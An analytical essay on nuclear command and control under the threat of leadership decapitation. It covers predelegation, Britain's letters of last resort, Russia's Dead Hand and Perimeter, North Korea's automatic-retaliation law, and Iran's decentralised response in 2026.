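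The incentive to strike a rival's leaders first grows with the chance that killing them would disable the rival's weapons. Suppose a government in a crisis puts the chance that its rival will attack at *q*, and that it would lose 100 in a nuclear attack, whether the rival was striking first or retaliating. If the government waits, it expects to lose 100*q*. If it strikes the leaders first, with a probability *d* of disabling the weapons, it expects to lose 100(1 − *d*). Striking first is the better choice once *q* is greater than 1 − *d*. If killing the leaders had only a 20% chance of disabling the weapons, the government would need to be more than 80% sure that an attack was coming. If the chance were 90%, it would need to be only more than 10% sure.

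This leaves out every other reason not to start a nuclear war, so the real thresholds would be higher. It also shows that centralised control is dangerous because a frightened rival needs less evidence before it strikes. A rival that sees no risk of attack has nothing to gain by striking first, however easily it could kill the other side's leaders.

The rival's leaders can also see this. If they think an enemy is about to cut them off from their weapons, they have a reason to fire first or hurriedly give others the authority to use them, and either would confirm the enemy's fears. The Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam argued in 2003 that India's deterrent would be credible only if others could see that its command system would survive an attack. India may have had particular reason to worry because its civilian leaders keep tight control of its weapons.

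No country has tried to disarm a nuclear power by killing its leaders, so there is no direct evidence of how well it would work. Governments' responses to the possibility are better documented. According to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), fear of a Soviet decapitation strike helped shape American policy in the late 1970s, and a 1980 presidential directive called for communications and leaders that could survive a nuclear war.

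### Successors, command posts and submarines

The argument depends on nobody else being able to give the order in time, but American law provides a long list of people who could. If the president dies, power passes to the vice-president, then to the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the members of the cabinet.

In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and the cyber-security specialist Kenneth Geers doubt that presidential succession would work in a nuclear war. An attack could kill many of the successors at once or cut them off, and few of them would know the war plans well enough to take over. The procedure might also be too slow. One alternative is for military command to pass from the president to the defense secretary and then to the most senior surviving officers. They warn that this could produce "multiple presidents"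 if officials lost contact and then came back while others were acting in their place.

Even in peacetime, leaders could be vague about who came next. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes notes of a briefing that President Johnson received in March 1964. According to the notes, if officers could reach neither the president nor the vice-president, authority would pass to Robert McNamara, the defense secretary. The vice-presidency was vacant at the time because Johnson had left it when Kennedy died, and by law the Speaker of the House was next in line.

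Successors help most when an enemy can't reach them all at once. Suppose ten people can give the order and an enemy has a 90% chance of eliminating any one of them. If those chances are independent, the enemy has only about a 35% chance of eliminating all ten. If all ten work in the same few streets in Washington, that chance may be close to 90%. But each of them might also give the order wrongly. If each has a one in a thousand chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about one in a hundred.

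Alternate command posts are meant to ensure that the order can still be given, without authorizing as many extra people to give it. The United States built an airborne command post for its leaders, as well as protected satellites and a radio network meant to keep working through a nuclear attack. These help only if someone with authority is on board or in contact. Hays recounts that surprise White House evacuations run by Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, exposed weaknesses in the plans for getting leaders out. Feaver and Geers add that a network able to withstand every conceivable attack would be prohibitively expensive, if anyone could build it at all.

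Submarines are the usual answer to the fear of a first strike because an enemy can't easily find them. But if a submarine's missiles needed a code that had been lost with the capital, its crew would survive the attack and be unable to fire back. Narang points out that American submarine crews in the Cold War could launch even if they lost contact with the national leadership, and that British crews can do so today. A submarine protects against decapitation only if it survives and its crew can fire without further help.

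The drawback is that the crew itself is the main protection against misuse. Instead of PALs, the US Navy relied on a launch procedure that used several keys and involved most of the people on board. It later added a coded control, which restrains a rogue crew but could again make the missiles depend on someone outside the submarine.

Submarines may not stay hidden either. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), the retired American general Jack Shanahan warns that AI systems able to locate them reliably could make a state less confident that it could retaliate. He thinks this would increase the temptation to strike first.

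### Eisenhower's instructions

President Eisenhower dealt with the problem by giving some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. The instructions to the bomber force survive, with many deletions, as the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. Certain commanders could use the weapons to defend the United States and its forces when there was clearly no time for the president, or someone acting in his place, to decide. They could retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States itself only if the attack was also confirmed and communication with the president was impossible. The authority lasted only until they could reach the president or a successor.

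Burr (2001) recounts in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* that Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording of the instructions so that nobody would assume authority to use nuclear weapons "through accident or misinformation". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to see them. Another document from the National Security Archive shows that he also objected to letting those commanders delegate the authority further without his approval, for example to the general in charge of the Seventh Army in Europe.

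Feaver and Geers list several advantages of predelegation besides reducing the effect of decapitation. It keeps the legal chain of command intact, because the commanders are carrying out the president's orders. The president can make the conditions as strict or as loose as he likes and take the authority back once communications return. Predelegation also costs almost nothing compared with hardened radio networks.

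A commander whom the president has authorised to act alone must be able to bypass the locks, so he needs everything required to issue a valid launch order, including any codes. He can therefore also issue an unauthorised order that looks genuine to everyone below him. The safeguard against this is his integrity, but even an honest commander may interpret his instructions broadly. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who led the bomber force, told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. LeMay was describing an attack he expected, while Eisenhower's instructions covered attacks that had begun.

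Instructions written in advance can also be wrong for the war that comes. Eisenhower's could have allowed a nuclear reply to a large enough conventional attack on American forces in Europe. The orders in force under Johnson, code-named Furtherance, called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and even if only one of the two countries was responsible.

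By October 1968 the Soviet Union and China had been quarrelling openly for years, but under the orders either could have suffered an all-out nuclear attack for something the other had done. Notes of a White House meeting that month, which the National Security Archive obtained, describe the purpose of the orders as preventing "a breakdown in the chain of command". Johnson's advisers recommended letting commanders respond against only one country, limit the response, and answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told Johnson that the old arrangement "was dangerous". Johnson approved the changes the next day.

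Secrecy weakened these arrangements as a deterrent, because they could not deter an enemy who did not know about them. One general told Congress that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons, but the instructions themselves stayed secret for decades. Publishing them in full, however, would have shown an enemy exactly who held the authority and on what conditions, and so let it plan around them. It is not publicly known whether any American commander has such authority today.

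### Letters of last resort

Britain handles the same problem with handwritten letters. Each new prime minister writes one to the commander of each of the country's four nuclear missile submarines, and it stays in a safe on board. The commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. One check is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. In the letter, the prime minister can tell the commander to retaliate, hold fire, use his own judgement or place the submarine under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

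An enemy who kills the prime minister can't cancel an order that is already at sea. The letters also leave the decision with an elected politician, unless that politician chooses to pass it to the commander. Because nobody else knows what the letters contain, a prime minister can privately decide against retaliation without making Britain easier to attack. The attacker in the earlier example, who would hold back if the chance of punishment was above 10%, would have to be more than 90% sure that the letter ordered restraint to feel safe.

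Most of the risk of a mistake comes from deciding when to open the letter. A submarine commander who hears nothing from London must work out whether London has been destroyed or the radio has failed. The commander checks for a BBC broadcast to try to find a second signal that would not fail for the same reason. If the letter orders retaliation, the prime minister who wrote it made that decision without knowing who would attack, how, or how many people would be left to protect. A survivor with better information might be unable to reach the submarine in time.

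The letter doesn't give anyone the physical ability to launch. The crew already has it, because otherwise they couldn't carry out an order to retaliate after London was destroyed. A commander who could persuade enough of the crew to help could in principle launch with the letter still in the safe. Britain accepts this constant risk to keep an ability to retaliate that it may never need. The Soviet Union also feared an attack that would wipe out its leadership, so it built Perimeter.

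### Who gains from the stop

Making a system stop without its controller protects it well against misuse but leaves it vulnerable to anyone who wants it to stop. A lock that works as designed keeps a thief from detonating a stolen bomb, but it also lets an enemy disable the bomb by killing the only person with the code.

The stop rewards an attack only if somebody benefits from the stop. Hostage value doesn't measure this benefit, because an attacker may gain a great deal from a stop that does the system's users little harm at first. For example, if an AI system that protected a bank against hackers shut down whenever its controllers disappeared, hackers would have a reason to make them disappear, even if customers noticed nothing for the first hour.

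The stop must also last long enough to be useful to the attacker. If a successor needs six hours to obtain the codes, the delay hardly matters for bombs in a depot, but it could mean losing missiles that an enemy can destroy in 30 minutes. The hackers might need only ten minutes. To remove the reward, a designer has to compare the time it takes to replace the controller with the time an attacker needs, and can help by shortening the first or lengthening the second.

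A controller can be replaced quickly only if someone else already has the authority or can get it without the controller's help. That person might use it too early or for the wrong purpose. Eisenhower tried to limit this danger by setting narrow conditions and ending the authority once the president could be reached, but he still had to trust his commanders to respect these limits.

To deter an attack on the controller, a backup also has to be public knowledge, but potential attackers needn't know who would take over or where that person is.

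## How does Russia's Dead Hand work, and what is it for?

The Soviet Union secretly prepared for the loss of its leaders, and the secrecy gave rise to legends. In the most popular one, a computer under the Ural Mountains launches all the country's remaining missiles if it loses contact with the Kremlin. In a 2009 interview on the American radio station KPBS, the presenter called the system "a doomsday machine of sorts".

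The real system is closer to Eisenhower's instructions than to Kahn's machine. Leaders who think an attack is under way give a protected command post permission to order retaliation. The officers there may order it only if nuclear weapons explode on their country's soil and they can no longer reach the leaders.

Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, explained in *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026) that "Dead Hand" is a loose name for this whole approach to command, which Russia still appears to use. Perimeter, which most descriptions confuse with Dead Hand, is only one of the communication systems that would carry the order.

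### From warning to launch

Podvig's account runs as follows, with some details from an earlier working paper, Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025).

1. Satellites or radars detect what looks like a missile attack. The alarm reaches the command centre of the General Staff, with a grade such as "a single target" or "a massive launch".
2. The duty officer there sets up a conference call with the country's leaders, probably including the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agree, they use their portable terminals, the "nuclear suitcases", to send a preliminary command.
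3. The preliminary command launches nothing. It makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order, which in peacetime it is not, and it authorises at least one reserve command post to issue such an order under certain conditions.
4. Everyone waits for nuclear explosions on the country's territory. If the leaders are still alive when these come, they decide whether to retaliate, and they may decide not to.
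5. If the reserve post has confirmed the explosions and has lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post, it can give the launch order itself.

This was the Soviet procedure, and Podvig allows that today's may differ in some respects.

The Soviet Union planned to strike back only after absorbing an attack, because American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos, and Soviet radars couldn't detect an attack early enough to give the leaders time to think. The plan came out of a dispute over strategy between rival Soviet missile designers in the late 1960s, which was so bitter that people called it the "small civil war". The government appointed a commission to settle it, and the commission recommended waiting out an attack and then retaliating with whatever had survived. This required somebody to be able to give the order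 after the first explosions, so the designers needed a substitute for leaders who might already be dead.

Dead Hand uses contact with the leadership as a presence signal, but losing contact doesn't by itself cause a launch. The officers at the reserve post can do nothing unless the leadership has already sent a preliminary command, and even then they need evidence of nuclear explosions. If these conditions are met and contact is lost, authority passes to the officers, who have to decide whether to retaliate.

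Planners did consider a true dead man's switch. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026), which summarises Podvig's earlier work, describes a design that the leaders would have activated in advance. The command missiles would then have launched automatically unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. The planners gave this up because they might have been unable to stop the process. A cut cable or a jammed radio would have looked the same as a dead government, so the kind of fault that stopped the train on the old British railcars could have started a nuclear war.

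### What Perimeter does

Perimeter's command missiles carry radio equipment instead of a warhead. When someone in a command post launches them, they fly over the country and broadcast the nuclear launch order to forces that have lost their normal communications. The first versions could reach only missile silos, and later ones could also reach mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers. Perimeter went on duty in January 1985, according to *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (2026), an article by the exiled Russian opposition figure Mikhail Khodorkovsky.

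One part of the process is automatic. Missiles in silos launch when they receive the broadcast, without any action by their crews. *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student essay by Beudot that relies heavily on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, reports that many Soviet officers who received a launch order in exercises tried to call headquarters to check it. Perimeter avoids that delay, but it also removes the crews' chance to question the order, which leaves the whole judgement to the few people who can launch the command missiles.

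Valery Yarynich, a colonel who helped build Perimeter, described a similar sequence to Nicholas Thompson for a *Wired* article. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) summarised his account. Officials first had to switch the system on in a crisis. It would then check for signs of a nuclear explosion with seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors. If it found them, it would try to contact the political and military leaders. If it couldn't reach them, the conditions for retaliation would be met.

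Someone still had to decide whether to launch. In a summary of the same article, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation described authority passing to a single man in a hidden bunker with a launch button. According to Beudot, the bunker holds three duty officers. Podvig writes that it is unknown how much freedom the operators have to decide.

Yarynich and Podvig differ more over names and timing than over substance. Thompson's *Wired* article uses "Perimeter" for the whole arrangement, while Podvig uses it only for the command missiles. In the article, leaders arm the system in a crisis. Podvig thinks they would normally send the preliminary command only after a warning of actual missiles. He takes much of the procedure from Yarynich's book *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation* (2003), which splits this step into a permission and a direct command. The book uses "preliminary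 command" for a different order, which only raises the alert level.

Dead Hand leaves the final decision to people in a protected command post. Khodorkovsky recounts that the American analyst Bruce Blair first revealed the system to the public, with Yarynich as his source, and that Yarynich later made this human role clear. People often assume the system is fully automatic because its sensors detect explosions and its silo missiles respond to the broadcast automatically.

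In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's department for the defence industry, complained in a memorandum that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had not received enough attention. Under the proposal, Soviet leaders would have switched on the automatic mode when nuclear war seemed imminent and told the enemy about it, presumably to discourage a decapitation strike. Belyakov's complaint is good evidence that the system did not run automatically at the time. It isn't evidence of what happened later, but Podvig knows of no document showing that the Soviet system ever worked in this mode.

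### The bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen

In September 2026 *The Sunday Times*, the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, a Russian group that Khodorkovsky founded, reported that Russia had greatly enlarged a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. The military calls the bunker Object 1335. The reporters used satellite images, photographs that soldiers had posted, and more than two million Russian procurement documents that Danwatch had collected from a public database during 2024.

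Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) lists what the army bought for the site between 2018 and 2024, including enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable. The Insider adds that the plans include at least 24 underground chambers, with about 2.5 kilometres between the main and emergency exits. Contractors also ordered air filters to protect against chemical, biological and radioactive contamination.

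Procurement records can show that a large bunker was built but not how a launch order would leave it, so the reporters relied on retired officers for that. Viktor Khalin, a retired major-general, had helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to work on new controls for it. He wrote in 2022 that work was under way to put Perimeter's automation system at Object 1335 on experimental duty. A colonel wrote in 2025 that the site had gone on full combat duty in 2023. In 2026, Khalin wrote that it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

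In an article for a veterans' newspaper, Khalin distinguished an "automated" mode from an "automatic" one. Khodorkovsky explains that in the automated mode, a person makes the final decision and can still hesitate or recheck the information. In the automatic mode, the leaders would have to activate the system beforehand, but retaliation could then go ahead without anyone making another decision, as Belyakov had wanted four decades earlier.

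Danwatch described the system as "reactivated", and many other outlets took this to mean that the Dead Hand had returned. Podvig told The Insider that "nothing was ever deactivated". He points out that the Dossier Center, which quoted him, avoided the word "reactivation" in its own story. A poster the Dossier Center found supports his claim that the system was never deactivated. It traces the military unit that runs the bunker back to proposals in the late 1970s for a command post with "absolute" protection. Surveyors chose the mountain partly because radio waves pass through its rock unusually well, and construction began in 1982.

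Outside experts suggested reasons for the upgrade. *Russia Has Modernised Its "Perimeter" Nuclear Retaliation System* (Yesina, 2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, quotes the American specialist Jeffrey Lewis, who thought Russia was worried about growing American capabilities. Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence at a Norwegian military academy, pointed to the bunker-busting bombs the United States had used in Iran. Podvig sees no sign of paranoia, since any nuclear state needs a command system that can survive an attack.

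Podvig also doubts that Khalin's automatic mode is new or very important. He writes that the system could have run this way in the 1980s, because instruments could check the remaining conditions once the leaders had sent the preliminary command. It makes little difference whether an officer deep in a mountain turns a key every time a red light comes on or a wire from the light turns it instead.

This is true only if the officer would never refuse. Podvig's own working paper describes the last step as an overall assessment of the situation by someone in the chain of command, which involves more than checking an indicator. That person might wait an hour, try another radio, or decide that retaliation would achieve nothing. So the automatic mode would remove a real safeguard if Russia ever used it. Khalin helped build the system and may be proud of it. His statements are evidence that the automatic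 mode exists, but not that anyone has switched it on.

Podvig worries more about automation at an earlier stage, when people or computers assess the warning data and leaders decide whether to send the preliminary command. Much of the assessment is already automatic in both the United States and Russia. A mistake there would come before all the other safeguards and reach leaders when they had only minutes to respond.

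### Did it calm the Soviet leaders?

The best argument for the Dead Hand is that it made waiting easier. A leader who thinks a first strike could prevent any reply can be sure of retaliating only by launching as soon as an alarm comes, before the missiles arrive. If the alarm is false, launching starts a war. A leader who trusts other people to retaliate can wait to find out whether the alarm is real.

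As a rough illustration, suppose a leader counts starting a war over a false alarm as a loss of 100, and dying without retaliating as a loss of 50. Damage from a real attack comes either way, so we can leave it out. If the chance that the alarm is real is *r*, launching at once has an expected loss of 100(1 − *r*). Waiting has an expected loss of 50*rf*, where *f* is the chance that a leader who waits would never get to retaliate. If *f* is 90%, launching at once is better only if the leader is more than 69% sure that the alarm is real. If a backup cuts *f* to 10%, that threshold rises to 95%.

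Beudot says Perimeter allowed the Soviet Union to abandon its policy of launching on warning. The dates don't fit Podvig's history, in which Soviet planners considered and rejected launching on warning more than a decade before Perimeter went on duty. In the early 1980s, as Perimeter was arriving, they were moving towards a faster response. They hardened their missiles so that they could launch during an attack instead of waiting for it to end, although they still meant to wait for the first explosions.

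Perimeter can therefore explain only part of any calm among the leaders, who also needed missiles that would survive an attack. Podvig cites one Soviet estimate that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Planners who thought that was enough had no reason to fire early to avoid losing the rest. But the surviving launchers would still have needed a launch order, which Perimeter and the reserve posts were meant to provide.

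Direct evidence about how the leaders felt is scarce. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes an interview study of former officials that found American analysts had underestimated how strongly Soviet leaders were deterred from using nuclear weapons. This is consistent with leaders being in no hurry to launch, but it doesn't link their caution to any backup system.

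Russia's recent doctrine also counts against the argument, because it suggests that Russia may plan to launch on warning despite having a backup that should make this unnecessary. The 2020 version reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if Russia receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. In 2024, the government extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be there mainly to keep an attacker guessing, and that Russia's geography still makes launching on warning a bad idea. Dvorkin (2015) saw no reason to believe that nuclear states had given up launch on warning as an option.

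The Dead Hand could calm only Soviet leaders, because the Soviet Union never tried to explain its procedures to the United States. American leaders could not take comfort from a Soviet willingness to wait that they didn't know about. When Thompson described the system to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey said he hoped to God the Soviets "were more sensible than that". An explanation might not have helped, since the West had shown considerable scepticism when the Soviet Union promised in 1982 never to use nuclear weapons first. But by keeping the system secret, the Soviet Union accepted its risks and gave up most of its value as a deterrent.

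### False alarms and obedient officers

Soviet operators knew their early-warning system was unreliable. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East was showing a senior party official how the equipment worked. He ran the main computer in training mode without telling his superiors, and the training data showed a missile attack from China. The alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The command centre of the early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land, and nobody had begun the launch procedure by then.

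The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983 also seems to have reached the General Staff automatically. In Podvig's reconstruction, Petrov reported up the chain that he judged the alarm to be false, but he could not have kept the alarm itself from his superiors, as the familiar version says he did. Podvig thinks that others would probably have reached the same conclusion without him. Even if they had not, under the usual procedure the leaders could at most have sent the preliminary command. Everyone would then have waited for explosions, and none would have come.

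The confirmation rule protects strongly against this type of mistake, because a computer fault can make false missiles appear on a screen but can't cause explosions. It protects much less if leaders launch on warning, since a false alarm could then be enough to trigger a launch. This is a good reason to share Podvig's concern about the early stages. Leaders might also send the preliminary command on evidence that would never persuade them to fire, because they know it is not a launch order.

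Beudot quotes Hoffman's worry that the crew of the reserve post, "if well drilled, would naturally push the button" once it had completed its short checklist. Yarynich hoped the officers would question an order. He called them a "last layer of sanity" and thought they might see no point in retaliating if half the globe was already gone.

The nearest thing to a test came in the mid-1970s, when a technical fault sent an order through the command chain of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles. Of about thirty command centres, only one, a division-level centre, followed the order and raised its unit's readiness. The others recognised the order as a mistake and, according to Beudot, either did nothing or called headquarters to ask whether it was genuine.

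Podvig calls this an erroneous preliminary command in his 2026 article. He explains in his working paper that the term comes from Yarynich, who meant an order to go on combat alert. Despite how the term sounds, the order would not have made a launch possible even if all thirty centres had obeyed it.

The episode is encouraging about Soviet officers, but less so about the Dead Hand. Only one of the thirty centres wrongly obeyed the order, so only one division went on alert. If the decision rests with a single reserve post, the outcome depends on whether its crew behaves like the 29 centres or like the one. The officers in the 1970s also had good reasons to doubt the order, because the world was at peace, they lost nothing by ignoring it, and they could pick up a telephone. A crew in the reserve post would be underground, believing that a nuclear war had begun, with nobody left to call.

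Secrecy makes it hard to know how such a crew would behave. It also makes it hard for the military to learn from errors, because people in one part of the system may never hear about a mistake in another. The designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. They could calculate failure rates for circuits, but nobody has enough experience of nuclear war to calculate them for officers in a bunker.

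### What limited the danger

The most important limit on the Dead Hand was that it was off by default. In peacetime, Soviet missiles could not receive a launch order, however badly the sensors malfunctioned or the officers acted. This kept the dangerous period short, because the system had to avoid error only after the leaders had sent the preliminary command. Kahn's machine would have had to run without error for decades.

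Requiring a command from the leaders left a gap in the deterrent, because an attack fast enough to kill them before they sent it would leave the reserve post without authority. Soviet leaders feared that American Pershing II missiles in Western Europe could reach Moscow in about six minutes. Arming the system when a crisis began, as Belyakov's proposal would have done, would have addressed this gap. But a crisis can last for weeks, and throughout that time the other conditions and the people in the bunker would have had to prevent a mistake without the main safeguard.

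Requiring several conditions helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose that during a crisis the sensors have a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly reporting explosions, and the reserve post has a one in 100 chance of losing contact with Moscow through some harmless fault. If the two are independent, the chance of both is one in 100,000. But one real nuclear bomb in Moscow, from an accidental launch or a terrorist group, would meet both conditions at once. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might have treated a single explosion as an accident and not retaliated, but a bomb in Moscow would kill the people most likely to show that restraint.

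If the bomb came without warning, the system would not launch, because the leaders would not have given the preliminary command. But once they had armed the system, only the officers in the reserve post could stop a launch. Leaving the final decision to people therefore mattered. An automatic mode would remove that safeguard, so it would be most dangerous in a crisis, which is when its supporters wanted to use it.

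Those officers would have very little information, whereas the leaders on the conference call could ask for a second radar reading, telephone Washington or wait. In January 1978, waiting another seven minutes would have been enough to settle the matter.

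## Does a promise of automatic retaliation protect a leader?

North Korea has publicly promised automatic retaliation, whereas the Soviet Union kept its plans secret. In September 2022, North Korea's parliament passed a law that gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over the country's nuclear weapons. Under the law, if an attack by hostile forces endangers the nuclear command system, including an attempt to disable the weapons by killing Kim, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance.

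*North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) interpreted the clause as an attempt to deter a decapitation strike, which American and South Korean forces had simulated in joint exercises. Kim's government wanted to convince its enemies that they would gain nothing by killing him.

### An old clause and a new one

North Korea amended its constitution in March 2026, and South Korea's government released a copy in May. Article 89 puts the nuclear forces under the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, an office Kim holds. It also lets the chairman "delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state's nuclear command organisation, according to the translation in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026). North Korea put the official text online in November. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole,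 2026) reports that this text matches the South Korean copy, and the Russian news agency Sputnik confirmed that it includes the delegation clause.

Several news outlets confused North Korea's constitution with its nuclear policy law in May. Sinkewicz (2026), in *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike*, quoted the "automatically and immediately" clause as a new constitutional provision and linked it to the recent killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The News International's *North Korea 'will fire nuclear weapon' if Kim is killed* (2026) gave much the same account but attributed the words to Article 3 of the nuclear policy law, which Davenport had quoted more than three years earlier. North Korea therefore made its promise long before Khamenei's death. Article 89 of the constitution only allows Kim to delegate and does not require anyone to launch.

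The new article may not have changed what North Korea would do in a war. According to a *Quick Take* on 38 North, a website that specialises in the country, the article very probably just made existing plans public, because arrangements for others to take over had most likely existed for years. The Institute for the Study of War treats delegation as new because North Korea had never mentioned it before. Both could be right, since a government can announce an old plan for the first time, but no outsider has seen the plans.

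Delegating launch authority is a hard choice for a dictator. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, an analysis of the 2022 law, describes two options for Kim. He could name a political successor, but the successor would need training, a separate command centre and enough standing to become a rival. After Kim's death, the successor might also decide not to retaliate, to save himself. Kim could instead give officers conditional authority to fire, but they might misjudge a confused situation, and his habit of replacing his generals suggests he doesn't trust them much. He could limit this risk by delegating authority over only the short-range weapons.

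The analysts thought the 2022 law came closest to another option, which they called the automatic model. Kim would prepare an order, and commanders would carry it out if he died or could no longer command. Kim still makes the decision, but the model works only for an all-out strike at targets chosen beforehand. The whole force also depends on one man and on his order reaching commanders, so an enemy who doubts that the order would arrive still has a reason to kill him.

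### What "automatically" leaves open

The clause applies when the command system is "in danger", which could be well before anyone has destroyed it or killed Kim. It doesn't specify who decides whether the danger is real. Kim could decide if he were alive and in contact, but the clause matters most when he is dead or out of contact.

"Automatically" could mean by a machine, or by officers who carry out a plan without waiting for another order. The law also has a command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, help him from decision to launch. The 38 North analysts took this as a sign that people would remain involved. Ankit Panda, a nuclear specialist quoted in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, thought a technical system was unlikely at the time. He expected something like a senior party official confirming that Kim had been killed, which would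 release the weapons.

An official who only has to confirm Kim's death has much less freedom than one who inherits his authority and can decide that retaliation would be pointless. Article 89 better fits an official who inherits authority, since Kim would not need to delegate it to someone who was only carrying out his order. But Kim can choose whether to delegate and on what conditions.

According to TASS's *North Korea legally seals its nuclear status*, North Korean law allows nuclear weapons to be used after an attack on the leadership, even if the attack is conventional. Officers in Russia's reserve command post are supposed to wait for nuclear explosions, but North Korean officers might have to distinguish between a foreign missile, a bomb planted by a rival general and a gas explosion in a bunker.

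A lost connection alone shouldn't count, because the clause requires an attack by hostile forces. But a cyberattack might count, and at a missile base it could look just like a broken cable. Suppose that in a tense week there is a 2% chance that a foreign attack will cut Kim off from his forces, and a 1% chance that illness, an accident or a technical fault will. If he falls silent, there is a two in three chance that an attack is the cause, so officers who launched on silence alone would be wrong a third of the time. In a quiet week, with a 0.01% chance of an attack and the same 1% chance of an innocent cause, they would be wrong about 99% of the time.

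A North Korean leader can go silent without having been attacked. Kim Jong Un disappeared from public view for about three weeks in April 2020, and foreign media speculated that he was dying or dead. When his father, Kim Jong Il, died in December 2011, the government kept the death secret for two days. Kim Jong Un's officers presumably knew more than foreigners did about his 2020 absence, but a government that conceals its leader's condition makes his silence harder for its own forces to interpret.

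The clause's vagueness may help Kim deter an attack, because an enemy has to worry that even a small one could trigger a nuclear strike. But it also makes it harder for the enemy to avoid triggering one. Under a plan called Kill Chain, South Korea would strike the North's missiles, and possibly its leaders, if a North Korean attack seemed imminent. If fighting broke out and South Korea bombed a radio station that also served the nuclear forces, neither side could be sure whether the clause applied.

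### What Iran did after Khamenei's death

Iran had no nuclear weapons, but it had prepared to fight without its leaders. On 28 February 2026, the first wave of US and Israeli strikes on the country killed Khamenei and at least half a dozen senior military and intelligence officials.

Iranian forces began retaliating quickly. The next day, *Iran will pick a new supreme leader in 'one or two days'* (Gambrell, Lidman and colleagues, 2026) reported missile and drone attacks on Israel and a growing number of Gulf Arab states, including Oman, which had long mediated between Iran and the West. On Monday, drones struck a gas facility in Qatar and a refinery in Saudi Arabia, and Qatar stopped supplying liquefied natural gas.

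Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the country's military units were isolated and following general instructions given in advance. He had a reason to say so, because he was also talking to the foreign ministers of Gulf states that Iranian missiles were hitting, and blaming isolated units made the attacks look less like his government's decision.

Other evidence supports much of his account. Reuters reported, in an article carried by The Jerusalem Post, that the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, had delegated authority far down the ranks before the attack because they expected to lose their commanders. Reuters spoke to six people with close knowledge of the Guards. Iran's deputy defence minister said on television that each figure in the command structure had named successors, covering three ranks.

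But the units weren't acting entirely on their own. A regime insider quoted in The Irish Times' *Iran executes Khamenei's plan to spread regional war* (2026) said that Khamenei and his commanders began working on a detailed plan after the previous summer's war with Israel. The insider added that forces on the ground knew what to do but were still fully coordinating with the command centre. The Guards also had a new head, Ahmad Vahidi, who attended every high-level meeting. Iran seems to have combined predelegation with rapid succession. People carried out the retaliation, and nothing in these accounts suggests that a machine started it.

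The attack on Oman may show the danger of giving orders in advance. bne IntelliNews' *Iran activates its Decentralised Mosaic Defence doctrine* reports speculation that a regional command struck an Omani port without higher approval. Nobody has shown this publicly, and Iran's leaders may have wanted to hit Oman. Kasra Aarabi, who researches the Guards, thought increasingly wild attacks on civilian targets might mean the command structure was breaking down. The attacks could also have been deliberate, meant to make the war worse for everyone.

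In June 2025, Israel killed several of Iran's top commanders at the start of a 12-day war. Axios' *How Israeli spies and pilots crippled an Iranian counterstrike* (2025) recounts that the United States and Israel expected fierce retaliation that night, but none came. The regime insider said that orders in that war had come from high up. The contrast suggests, but doesn't prove, that advance instructions helped in 2026. Israeli deception also contributed to the lack of retaliation that night in 2025, and by 2026 Iran had had eight months to prepare for another attack.

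Iran therefore kept fighting after Khamenei was killed, but its preparations didn't save him. Its doctrine of fighting in dispersed units dated from 2005, yet it caught the United States off guard, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The attackers may have underestimated the retaliation, or expected it and attacked anyway. Khamenei's plan was a way for the regime to outlive him, and he may not have been trying to protect his own life. He was 86, the insider and some experts believed that he expected to die a martyr, and he had stayed in his compound despite the threat.

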